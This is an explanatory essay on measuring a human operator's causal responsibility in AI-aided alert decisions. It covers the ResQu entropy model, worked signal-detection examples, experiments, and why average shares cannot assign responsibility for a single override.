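# Human responsibility for one decision made with AI, and why average measures of human control do not settle it

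## Responsibility gaps and two questions about human responsibility

People now make many decisions with software that gathers and evaluates information for them. Programs screen bank transfers for fraud, monitor patients in intensive care and mark suspicious areas on medical scans, and a person then decides what to do about each warning. When one of these decisions ends in harm, employers, investigators and courts want to know how responsible that person was. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have tried to answer, but they often mean different things by "responsible".

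*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) analyzes a single event in which an operator overrides a correct alert. An alert system flags an item as a signal, the thing it is meant to detect, such as a fraudulent transfer. The operator has independent evidence that strongly suggests the item is noise, meaning that nothing is wrong, and so overrides the alert. The missed signal leads to a loss. Douer and Meyer, both engineers at Tel Aviv University, have done much of the quantitative work on this subject.

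Someone reviewing the loss can ask how responsible this operator was for this result, and also how much operators contribute to results over many uses of the system. The two questions serve different purposes, but they are easy to confuse because they concern the same people and the same machine. A disciplinary panel needs an answer to the first, while a designer choosing between two versions of the system needs an answer to the second. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed the best-known measure of this general pattern, intended for designers, in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The ResQu model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the "average causal contribution of the human over distributions of future events".

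### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in 1968 with a story about a ship's captain, which Deborah G. Johnson quotes in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

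Role responsibility is the duties that come with a person's position, whether or not that person can influence the result. The captain had to keep his passengers safe, and the operator has to decide about each flagged item. Causal responsibility is how far a person's actions, or an event such as a storm, contributed to an outcome. It does not by itself imply blame. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign is causally responsible for the crash but may be blameless.

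Legal responsibility means liability to be punished or to pay compensation. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a claimant alleging negligence in a common-law country must establish that the person owed a duty of care, breached it, and by the breach caused a harm within the scope of the duty. An operator who overrode an alert for good reasons may not have breached that duty, however large the loss.

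According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require at least that the person had a causal connection to the outcome, could consider the likely consequences, and acted freely. Porter and colleagues add that it is reasonable to ask someone who meets conditions like these for their reasons, but that blame also requires the person to have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The operator owes an explanation for the override, and whether the operator deserves blame depends on how good that explanation is.

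According to Porter and colleagues, legal liability and moral responsibility both require causal responsibility, but causal responsibility is not enough for either. The law has exceptions. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Still, for a person at a screen, legal and moral responsibility mostly do depend on causal responsibility. A measure of causal responsibility therefore provides only part of what a judgement about blame needs, and the duties and standards have to come from elsewhere.

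Role and causal responsibility can also differ, and automation makes this more common. Douer and Meyer give several reasons. An operator may have a duty without the authority to carry it out, or may have formal authority but be unable to use it well because the system is too opaque. An operator may also be free to override every decision and still barely change the distribution of outcomes, because the machine is nearly always right or because the operator's own evidence is poor. An organisation that writes "the operator is responsible for the final decision" into a job description assigns only role responsibility.

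Role responsibility is mostly about what a person should do from now on, while liability and blame concern something that has already happened. Causal responsibility can concern either the future or the past. A designer can predict how much operators will contribute to future decisions, and an auditor can calculate how much they contributed last year. The auditor's figure describes the past but is still an average over many decisions, so the distinction between past and future is not the same as the distinction between one event and many.

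### Two meanings of "responsibility gap"

Writers have used the term "responsibility gap" for two different problems. In the first, a harm seems to call for a responsible person, but none can properly be named. In the second, the human's part cannot be determined.

The older one comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who has this control. The operator is responsible for the consequences when the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

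Machines that keep learning after delivery upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift in an office tower that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him or her to miss a meeting in an expensive delay. The lift had been adjusting its own parameters to the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this failure. Matthias's gap consists of the machine actions that nobody controlled enough to take responsibility for, so that blaming anyone would offend our sense of justice.

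Matthias also considers a reply that is relevant to any average measure. The manufacturer could say that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. Matthias argues that this statistic is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question" because it doesn't guarantee against errors.

Later writers have divided this gap into different versions, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing emergencies, lists four. There may be nobody whom others can legitimately blame, nobody who can explain a decision to the people it affected, or no public body that gives citizens an explanation. The fourth arises before any harm, when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent it. The paper adds that a nominal human supervisor closes none of these gaps. Writers disagree about whether the gaps are a real problem, and *The Accountability Horizon*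 (2026) divides the opposing camps into "fatalists" and "deflationists".

For Douer and Meyer, the responsibility gap is an inability to measure how much the human contributed when a person and a system jointly collect information, interpret it and act. Their 2023 paper cites Matthias for the phrase, but he asks whether it would be just to hold anyone responsible, while they ask how to divide up the causal contributions. Better measurement could close their gap without closing his. We might learn that an operator supplied most of the information behind a decision and still find that the operator had no fair chance of getting it right.

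The term "responsibility gap" also has a use for group decisions, which Naumov and Tao (2025) study mathematically in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. Suppose two senators vote on a proposal and a vice president votes only to break a tie. If both senators vote no, none of the three could have secured a different result alone, so no individual is responsible under the definition Naumov and Tao use. This gap arises from the voting rule and would exist without any machine.

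The override at the start of this section hardly raises Matthias's problem, because the alert system follows a fixed rule and does not learn during use. The operator had independent evidence and made the final decision, so there is an obvious person to question. It is still unclear how much of the decision and its bad result to attribute to that person, which is the gap Douer and Meyer describe.

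### The example system

Douer and Meyer describe the system behind the override in enough detail to allow calculations. In their example, 20% of all items are signals. This is the prior probability, or the chance that an item is a signal before anyone has looked at it.

Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, to measure how well each party can tell signals from noise. *Signal Detection Theory*, by Heeger, introduces the subject with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. The evidence is ambiguous because some healthy tissue looks suspicious and some tumours look harmless. The theory represents the evidence as a number that tends to be higher for signals than for noise, with some overlap between the two. Detection sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average value for signals and the average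 value for noise, in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the observer cannot tell signals from noise.

The system has a d' of 2.0 and the operator a d' of 1.5. If each classified items using a cutoff halfway between the noise and signal averages, the system would be correct about 84% of the time and the operator about 77%. On the operator's scale, noise averages 0 and signals average 1.5. In the override event, the operator's reading was −1.5, which is low even for noise. That reading is about 29 times as likely when the item is noise as when it is a signal.

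Halfway is usually the wrong place for the line. The decision threshold (Douer and Meyer call it the response criterion) is how strong the evidence must be before the observer calls something a signal, and the best threshold depends on how common signals are and on what each mistake costs. A correct answer of either kind is worth +10 in the example. A false alarm, which means accepting noise as a signal, costs 10, and a miss costs 20. (The paper once prints the payoff for a miss as 20, without the minus sign. Its calculation uses −20, which is also the only value that fits a scheme meant to make misses expensive.)

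Noise is four times as common as signals, which is a reason to be more cautious about calling an item a signal. A mistake about noise turns +10 into −10, a difference of 20, while a mistake about a signal turns +10 into −20, a difference of 30, which is a reason to call items signals more readily. Multiplying 4 by 20/30 gives a threshold of about 2.7, so an observer should call an item a signal only when the evidence is at least 2.7 times as likely for a signal as for noise. With this threshold, the system flags 69% of signals and 7% of noise.

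| Feature of the example system | Value |
|---|---|
| Items that are signals | 20% |
| Detection sensitivity (d') of the system | 2.0 |
| Detection sensitivity (d') of the operator | 1.5 |
| Payoff for accepting a signal | +10 |
| Payoff for rejecting noise | +10 |
| Payoff for accepting noise (false alarm) | −10 |
| Payoff for rejecting a signal (miss) | −20 |
| Signals that the system flags | 69% |
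| Noise that the system flags | 7% |

The analysis also assumes that the operator and the system look at different, uncorrelated properties of the item, that the operator knows the system's error rates, and that the operator's choice alone determines what happens.

An alert raises the probability that an item is a signal from 20% to 72%. The 72% is the posterior probability, which is the probability after taking the evidence into account. Out of 1,000 items, 200 are signals, and the system flags about 138 of them. It also flags about 56 of the 800 noise items, so about 138 of 194 alerts are correct, or 71%. (The unrounded rates give the 72% that Douer and Meyer report.) More than a quarter of alerts are therefore still false. Without an alert, the probability of a signal falls to a little under 8%.

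The operator should therefore adjust the threshold depending on whether the system gives an alert. Without the system, the threshold of 2.7 corresponds to a reading of about 1.4 on the operator's scale. The best cut-off drops to about −0.15 after an alert and rises to about 2.15 without one. The operator's reading of −1.5 was below all three cut-offs.

### Entropy

The last tool is entropy, which comes from information theory and measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the most that anything with two outcomes can have. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, since there is nothing left to find out. In between, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The general formula takes the probability p of each outcome, multiplies it by the base-2 logarithm of p, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

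H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each item in the example system has a 20% chance of being a signal, so the uncertainty about it, measured as entropy, is 0.72 bits. Learning what the system did reduces this uncertainty on average. The average uncertainty that remains, called the conditional entropy, is about 0.48 bits.

Uncertainty can rise in individual cases. After silence, it drops to 0.39 bits because the item is now very probably noise. After an alert, it rises to 0.86 bits because an item that was probably noise might now well be either noise or signal. Average uncertainty still falls because alerts are much rarer than silence.

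## Measuring the human's average share over repeated use

A team designing a fraud alert system has to decide, before there is any bad outcome to investigate, whether the system should block transfers by itself or pass its warnings to a bank employee, and what that employee should be able to see. Regulators who require a human decision-maker also write their rule before most of the decisions happen. Both need to know how much the person will affect decisions across the whole range of cases the system will handle.

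Douer and Meyer built the ResQu model to measure the human's average share over repeated use. A designer who learns early that the operator will change almost nothing, despite having the right to override the machine, can still give the operator more meaningful duties or leave the operator out. An organisation that never learns this may hold an employee responsible for decisions that the machine in effect makes. Douer and Meyer also expect people who contribute very little to lose motivation or interfere too much, either of which would make the whole system perform worse.

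### The formula

In the model, Z is the action that is finally carried out, such as accepting or rejecting an item, and H(Z) is its entropy. The conditional entropy, H(Z | machine variables), is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the machine measured, concluded and recommended for every item. The average human share is this remaining uncertainty as a fraction of the total:

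Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine variables) / H(Z)

Douer and Meyer assume that no information gets lost or garbled inside the system, so any variation that the machine's variables leave unexplained must come from the human.

A share of 0 means that the machine's variables determine the action every time. An operator who presses "confirm" whenever a light comes on has a share of 0, no matter how often he or she presses it. A share of 1 means that the action is statistically independent of the machine, so knowing the machine's output doesn't help predict the action.

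A high share doesn't mean that the human decides well. An operator who ignored every alert and tossed a coin would also have a share of 1, because the alerts wouldn't help anyone predict the toss. The formula measures influence over actions, and Z does not record whether an action was right.

To apply the formula to a real system, an analyst needs the probability of each combination of machine output and human action, which can come from known properties of the system or from records of its use. The calculation assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities describing the human, the system and the environment don't change during the period. It also assumes ergodicity, meaning that one long record represents how the system behaves in general. If operators are still learning, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the share stabilizes. They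 add that designers often don't need exact inputs, since a rough ratio between the machine's ability and the human's can narrow the share to a limited range.

### The share in the example system

The following new calculation applies Douer and Meyer's formulas to the example system. The operator makes the final choice and learns from the system only whether there is an alert. The operator's share is therefore the uncertainty about their choice that remains once we know whether there was an alert, divided by the total uncertainty about that choice.

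The system gives an alert for about 193 of every 1,000 items (194 with the rounded rates). After an alert, the operator's best cut-off is −0.15, and 95% of signals and 56% of noise items give readings above it. Without an alert, the cut-off rises to 2.15, and 26% of signals and 1.6% of noise items exceed it. Combining these rates with the system's own gives the following numbers per 1,000 items.

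| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 162 | 31 | 193 |
| No alert | 28 | 779 | 807 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The operator accepts 19% of all items, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.701 bits. After an alert the operator accepts 84% of items, and the entropy is 0.635 bits. Without an alert the operator accepts 3.4%, and the entropy is 0.215 bits. Weighting these two values by how often each situation occurs gives 0.296 bits:

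Resp(Z) = 0.296 / 0.701 ≈ 42%

The operator goes against the system on only 59 of the 1,000 items (31 rejected alerts and 28 items accepted without an alert), or about 6%. The 42% share is therefore not the fraction of decisions the operator makes. It is much larger than 6% because most decisions are easy to predict, and these disagreements account for much of the uncertainty.

The share also doesn't measure how much the operator improves the decisions. The system alone would classify about 885 of the 1,000 items correctly, and the system and operator together classify about 906 correctly.

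### What raises and lowers the share

Douer and Meyer prove two propositions about the human's share, assuming a rational human who knows the machine's error rates and values outcomes as the machine's designers do. The first is that the share falls as the machine's detection sensitivity increases and rises as the human's does. A rational operator follows a more sensitive machine's alerts more often because they are more informative, but needs them less when the operator's own sensitivity is higher.

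The second result is that the human's share approaches 0 as the machine becomes far more sensitive than the human, and approaches 1 in the reverse case. The proof uses a limit on the pair's combined d', which can't exceed the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities if their evidence is independent. For the example system this limit is 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the machine alone. For a machine with a d' of 3 and a human with a d' of 1, the limit is about 3.2, so the human can add little.

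Douer and Meyer calculated numerically how quickly the share falls, for sensitivities between 0.6 and 3 and with the same signal frequency and threshold as in the example system. The share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and very close to 0 when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the example system's d' rose from 2.0 to 3.0, the operator's share would drop from 42% to about 12% by the same formulas, although the operator's ability and job description would not change.

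A human and a machine with equal sensitivities don't always have equal shares of responsibility. If both sensitivities are high, the human's share is between 40% and 60%. If both are low, it is between 60% and 80%, because the machine's advice is too poor to change many decisions and the operator must rely on their own judgement.

The human's share can also rise when the user and the machine's designers value outcomes differently. Suppose the designers care far more about avoiding misses than false alarms, and set the system to alert on very weak evidence. A user who cares more about false alarms will then learn little from an alert. Douer and Meyer considered a machine three times as sensitive as its user. The human share was under 10% when the user's and machine's thresholds were similar, but rose to between 40% and 50% when they differed by a factor of more than ten.

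A high share may mean that the operator has valuable independent evidence, or that the machine is badly matched to its user. The share is therefore a poor target for designers to maximise, but it is still useful for comparing designs when they know why it changed.

### Why Douer and Meyer call "human in the loop" rules misleading

Douer and Meyer's main example concerns weapons that find and classify targets automatically. US policy at the time required such weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. UK policy required human involvement whenever an offensive system attacked a target. Douer and Meyer argue that a weapon could comply with both policies while its operator had almost no influence on which targets it attacked.

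Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, repeat an example of an operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises a shot whenever a light goes on. The operator approves every shot but has no information apart from the light, so the human's share is 0. They see the same problem in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can comply by adding an employee who then relies almost entirely on the system's output.

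In the weapons debate, a human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. In Douer and Meyer's model, the human can have the same share of responsibility in both arrangements, because the operator sees the same information and can choose the same actions in each, and the model ignores time pressure.

This is a strong argument against rules that require only a person's presence. It is a weaker argument that a person with a low share is useless, because the formula weights cases by how often they occur and takes no direct account of the stakes. Suppose a machine chooses each of two actions half the time, and an operator reverses one decision in 10,000, at moments that the machine's data can't predict. The operator's share is about 0.15%, even if each reversal prevents a disaster. A regulator worried about rare catastrophes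 would need to examine those cases separately. Douer and Meyer nevertheless propose the share as a measure of "meaningful human control", arguing that such control requires at least some causal responsibility.

### Two laboratory experiments

The worked example assumes an operator who combines all the evidence perfectly. Douer and Meyer ran two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University to test how far real people differ from this ideal.

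In the first, 60 students acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. In each trial, a rectangle appeared on the screen and the student decided whether it represented an intact or defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A small square showed a classification system's result, red for defective and green for intact. Of every 50 items, 20 were defective. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

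The lengths overlapped heavily for half the students, which limited their own d' to 1.0. The other half had an easier task, with a d' of 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with a weak system (d' of 1.0) and 100 with a strong one (d' of 2.3). Half of the students in each condition used the weak system first, which made four groups of 15. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice.

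Douer and Meyer calculated each student's share from what the student did, and compared it with the share of a perfectly rational user. Students also rated, from 1 to 7, statements about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for how responsible each student felt, with higher scores meaning they felt more responsible.

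| Student's d' | System's d' | Predicted share | Measured share | Students' own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' behaviour changed in the direction the model predicts. They contributed less when the system was strong, and the better inspectors contributed more than the weaker ones with either system.

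The large exception is the weak inspectors with the strong system, whose measured share was 46% instead of 12%. Their cut-offs for the evidence they required after a red square and after a green one should have been 3.9 standard deviations apart, but on average they were only 2.0 apart. As a result, the combined d' of student and system was 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so these students would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the coloured square.

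The weak inspectors had noticed that the strong system was better than the weak one but, in Douer and Meyer's explanation, they overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. On a 7-point scale, they rated their own ability 4.5 on average, not far below the good inspectors' average of 5.3.

The second experiment tested the prediction about different preferences. Another 30 students, all with a d' of 1.0, used two systems that both had a d' of 2.3. One had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other gave a red square on such weak evidence that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and also 65% of intact ones. Only about half of its red squares were correct, while 99% of its green ones were.

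The model predicts a share of 12% with the matching system and 73% with the mismatched one. The measured shares were 43% and 85%, and the students' own ratings rose from 2.3 to 4.2. As predicted, the students took on much more of the work when the system's threshold didn't suit them. With the matching system, they repeated the mistake from the first experiment, and it was almost the same size. With the mismatched system, they used the red squares nearly as well as they could but gave much too little weight to the green ones.

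Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and average measured shares was 0.98, so the model ranks the situations well. But a high correlation doesn't make the predicted percentages accurate. In a straight-line fit, the measured share rises by only about 6 points for every 10-point rise in the predicted share. People adjusted to the machine less than a rational user would, and the lowest measured share was 43%, compared with a lowest prediction of 12%. A designer who used the predicted figure would expect operators to follow a strong system much more closely than these students did.

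The students' ratings also followed their measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the averages. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. However, they put the ratings and the shares on a common scale before comparing their levels, so the results show that students knew when they were contributing more and when they were contributing less, but can't show whether they overestimated their contribution. The ratings also depended more on how good students thought the system was than on what they had contributed.

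Most participants were engineering undergraduates doing a very simple task. They learned after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that fraud analysts and radiologists often don't get. It should have helped the weak inspectors recognise how much better the strong system was, so people who get less feedback may misjudge their systems even more. Douer and Meyer also note that all these measures are averages and do not evaluate responsibility for one past event.

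### A dairy control room

In a cheese factory in Israel, sensors on 30 milk containers signal to the control room when a container is empty and needs cleaning. About once a month, a sensor has an electrical fault and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the cleaning button, detergent ruins the milk. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) calculated the operator's share of responsibility in this situation in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*.

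Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so the factory gets nearly 3,900 true alerts a month for each false one. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. So if an operator gets an alert for a container they believe still has milk in it, the probability that it is empty is still 99.8%.

Climbing up to check takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right. Cleaning a full container costs about 5,040 shekels on average. When an operator doubts an alert, the expected cost of an unnecessary check is about 748 shekels, compared with about 11 for cleaning without checking, so the best policy is to obey every alert. Under that policy, once we know what the sensor reported, we know what the operator will do, so the operator's share is 0.

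The researchers then described three incidents to five employees. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The control room operator who answered the questionnaire thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The supervisor, quality manager and finance chief who answered it held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the production worker judged similarly. Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, and one person in each job is too few to show how common such views are.

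The supervisor's reason was that the operator could have called him. The calculation leaves this out, because it assumes that the operator has only a memory that is right nine times in ten and can respond only by cleaning or by climbing up to inspect. At the paper's prices, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert reaches about 13%. A phone call would cost much less than a 15-minute inspection, so it could be worthwhile at a much lower chance. The result of 0 is also the share of an ideal operator, and real operators who sometimes stopped to check would have a higher share.

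Organisations can also test directly whether a person improves the result. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice over which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. The experiment didn't calculate a human share, but its comparison of quality might be more useful to a bank deciding whether to keep its advisers.

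### Changing conditions and changing roles

Operators get tired, and many decisions develop over time as new evidence arrives. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, developed a model that drops the assumption of stationarity. They based it on causation strength and applied it to a decision between two categories under changing conditions.

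Saad and Meyer found that a machine needs high detection sensitivity to have much influence on the human, but that high sensitivity isn't enough, because even a very good machine is unlikely to change the mind of a very good human. Only certain combinations of human and machine ability give the machine a major influence. Near these combinations, a change in the human's ability, such as from fatigue, can greatly affect the human's causal responsibility. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff" and say that designers and regulators should take it into account.

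The simpler ResQu formula can illustrate why fatigue matters. Suppose fatigue reduces the d' of the operator in the example system from 1.5 to 1.0. The table gives new calculations for an operator who notices the change and relies more on the system, and for one who doesn't notice and keeps the old cut-offs.

| Situation | Human share | Decisions against the system, per 1,000 | Average payoff per item |
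|---|---|---|---|
| Rested operator | 42% | 59 | 7.6 |
| Tired operator who adjusts | 20% | 22 | 7.2 |
| Tired operator who does not notice | 42% | 61 | 7.0 |
| System alone | 0% | 0 | 7.1 |

The operator who adjusts loses half their share during a shift, so an average over the whole shift would describe neither the beginning nor the end. The operator who doesn't notice keeps the same share as before, but the payoff is now slightly lower than if the system had worked alone. A company that monitored only the human share would miss this problem. The laboratory results make the second case quite plausible, since the weak inspectors there also gave too little weight to a system that was better than they were.

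How an organisation describes the operator's role can also change the share. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, ran a signal detection experiment with 400 participants. Depending on the condition, participants either made the decision with advice from the automation or only supervised the automation as it decided. They tended to contribute less when supervising.

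This result qualifies the earlier claim that being "in the loop" and being "on the loop" can give a person the same share. That claim holds for a perfectly rational operator who has the same information and options in both roles. Real people seem less inclined to go against a decision the machine has already made than against a recommendation. Saad and Meyer adapted the model to include this effect, and its predictions generally matched the participants' behavior.

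## Why the average cannot settle a single case

Suppose a bank has worked out that its fraud analysts have, on average, a 42% share in the decisions they make with an alert system, the same share as the operator in the example system. One analyst then overrides a correct alert and the bank loses money. A manager can't conclude from the average that this analyst is 42% responsible for the loss.

Douer and Meyer reject this kind of inference. They write that computing the share is "not feasible" for a single past event, and they developed two other measures for such events. When they introduced the ResQu model, they considered an existing measure of whether one person's action made the difference to one known outcome, but decided it would be of little use to designers.

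They call the calculation unfeasible because one event doesn't supply the necessary probabilities. Even if a manager could estimate those probabilities from years of good records, several other problems would remain.

### A single event has no entropy

Entropy depends on how probable each possible action is. The record of one override has only one value for each variable. The system gave an alert, the operator's reading was −1.5, and the operator rejected the item. If we treat this record as the whole distribution, the rejection has a probability of 1. H(Z) and the conditional entropy are then both 0, so the share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

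The manager could instead take the probabilities from earlier events and ask how surprising this one rejection was. Information theory measures the surprise of an event as −log₂ p, where p is its probability, and entropy is the average of this surprise. Operators in the example system reject 81% of all items, so a rejection carries 0.30 bits of surprise. They reject only 16% of flagged items, so the same rejection carries 2.64 bits for someone who knows about the alert. Dividing the second number by the first, as the ResQu formula does with entropies, gives 870%, which can't be a share because it exceeds 100%. For an operator who accepts a flagged item, the same calculation gives roughly 10%.

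For a whole distribution, the formula never gives more than 100%, because knowing the machine's output can't make actions harder to predict on average. But knowing the output can make a particular action more surprising, as it does when a person overrides the machine.

### Unlike events in one average

In the example system, the operator's choice is more uncertain after an alert (about 0.64 bits) than after silence (about 0.22 bits). Alerts therefore account for about 41% of the uncertainty that the formula attributes to the operator, although they make up only 19% of items.

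The formula can't give a useful share for alerts alone, which is what an investigator who knows there was an alert would want. The system's output is the same for every flagged item, so knowing it doesn't help predict what the operator will do. The conditional entropy then equals the total entropy, and the share is 100%. The same is true for unflagged items. The 42% appears only when we mix the two groups, because the formula measures how far the operator's actions change along with the machine's output. That output has to vary, so we can't bring the figure closer to a single event by leaving out events that were different.

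Overridden alerts also differ greatly from one another. The best cut-off after an alert is about −0.15, so an operator with a reading of −0.2 should reject the flagged item, but the decision is close. The item still has a 38% chance of being a signal, and with these payoffs accepting becomes the better choice at 40%. For an operator with a reading of −1.5, the chance is only 8%. The formula counts both overrides as the same, although the second operator had far better grounds for rejecting the item.

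The operator's condition may vary too, as in the earlier example of fatigue, and the loss may have happened late in the shift.

### Variation without control

The share also has little to do with whether the operator was in control. The table illustrates this by applying the formula to five hypothetical operators of the example system.

| Operator's policy | Uncertainty left once we know the machine's output (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Human share | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
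|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines all the evidence as well as possible | 0.296 | 0.701 | 42% | 906 |
| Flips a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 100% | 500 |
| Always agrees with the system | 0 | 0.708 | 0% | 885 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 0.708 | 0% | 115 |
| Rejects every item | 0 | 0 | No value | 800 |

The coin flip is independent of the alert, so both entropies are one bit and the coin-flipper's share is 100%. This operator examined and understood nothing, and loses an average of 1 point per decision, whereas the system alone would earn 7.1.

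The operator who always agrees with the system accepts exactly the 19% of items that it flags. The alerts therefore account for all 0.708 bits of uncertainty, and the operator's share of responsibility is 0.

Suppose two operators always agree with an AI system. One has an override button that is disconnected. The other has a working button, considers each item, and decides every time to go along with the system. Their records are identical, so both have a share of 0. But only the second operator could have refused a harmful decision, and that difference matters a great deal for most questions about blame. A record of what people did can't show, by itself, what else they could have done.

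An operator who reverses every one of the system's decisions gets nearly nine in ten cases wrong. This operator still has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the system's output can predict the action perfectly.

Douer and Meyer could reply that their theoretical results assume a rational operator, who wouldn't toss coins or contradict a good system. This is a fair answer for a designer predicting the share, but not for a manager calculating it from actual records, where some employees may well be guessing. It also doesn't address the operator who always agrees, because always agreeing can be rational, as it was in the Israeli cheese factory.

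### Effects of causes and causes of effects

A measure based on outcomes rather than actions would avoid these problems. The bank could record how often losses follow when analysts override alerts and how often they follow when analysts comply. Statisticians have studied what we can infer from such figures about one person's case, mostly for drugs and illness.

In 2014, more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. As Dawid and Musio (2021) explain in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, the women had to establish both general causation, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and specific causation, that it did cause diabetes in the individual women whose cases the court examined. Pfizer won. The court found no adequate proof of general causation for the three lower doses, though it was willing to consider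 it for the highest, 80 mg. It also found that the women in the two test cases had not established specific causation.

Dawid and Musio call the general problem the "effects of causes" and the individual one the "causes of effects". Philip Dawid had earlier worked out the implications for courts with the legal scholar David Faigman and the statistician Stephen Fienberg. To make the distinction clearer, Dawid and Musio list four questions about a patient they call Juanita, and the same four arise about our operator:

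- Forecasting: an operator has overridden an alert. How likely is a loss?
- Backcasting: there has been a loss. Did the operator override an alert?
- Decision: an operator is thinking of overriding an alert. Would a loss be more likely than after complying?
- Attribution: an operator overrode an alert and there was a loss. Did the loss happen because of the override?

Good records of similar cases can answer the first two questions. The decision question is harder because operators don't override at random, but a well-designed experiment can answer it. Attribution is a different kind of question because we already know that the override and the loss both happened, so there is no event left whose probability we could look up. We still don't know how the override and the loss are connected.

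Courts often approach this with the "but for" test, checking whether the harm would have happened without the person's action. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe the same transfer both with and without an override.

### How far outcome statistics can go

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, gave the "but for" test a probabilistic form in 1999, called the probability of necessity. It is the probability that a harm which followed an action would not have occurred without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how precisely we can determine this probability from statistics on outcomes. Usually we can determine only a range.

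In an invented example, a company decides at random whether to override or comply with each alert, then compares the results. Few companies would do this with real alerts, but random assignment gives the best statistical evidence. Harm follows 8% of overrides and 5% of compliances. Later, an operator overrides an alert and harm follows. How likely is it that complying would have prevented the harm?

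For a randomised comparison, Tian and Pearl's lower limit is the difference between the two rates of harm, divided by the rate after an override:

(8% − 5%) / 8% = 37.5%

If overriding were no more harmful than complying, the lower limit would be 0. The upper limit is the rate of harmless outcomes after compliance divided by the rate of harm after an override, capped at 100%. Here, 95% divided by 8% is more than 100%, so the upper limit is 100%. The probability of necessity could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

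Suppose that, out of 1,000 alerts, overriding all of them would lead to harm in 80 cases and complying with all of them would lead to harm in 50. The experiment gives us these two totals, but not how many alerts would lead to harm either way.

| What would happen | Alerts, if the two groups overlap fully | Alerts, if they don't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Harm after either choice | 50 | 0 |
| Harm only after an override | 30 | 80 |
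| Harm only after compliance | 0 | 50 |
| No harm after either choice | 920 | 870 |
| Probability that a harmful override was necessary for the harm | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |

Both columns fit the experiment perfectly. A bigger experiment would make the 8% and the 5% more precise, but it would not narrow the range between the two columns. Tian and Pearl proved that these limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

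One such assumption is that overriding an alert never prevents harm. That rules out alerts for which only compliance would be harmful, so the first column must be right and the probability is exactly 37.5%. The equivalent assumption may be sensible for a poison, which rarely saves a life. It makes little sense for overrides, because the power to override exists to prevent the harm a false alert would cause.

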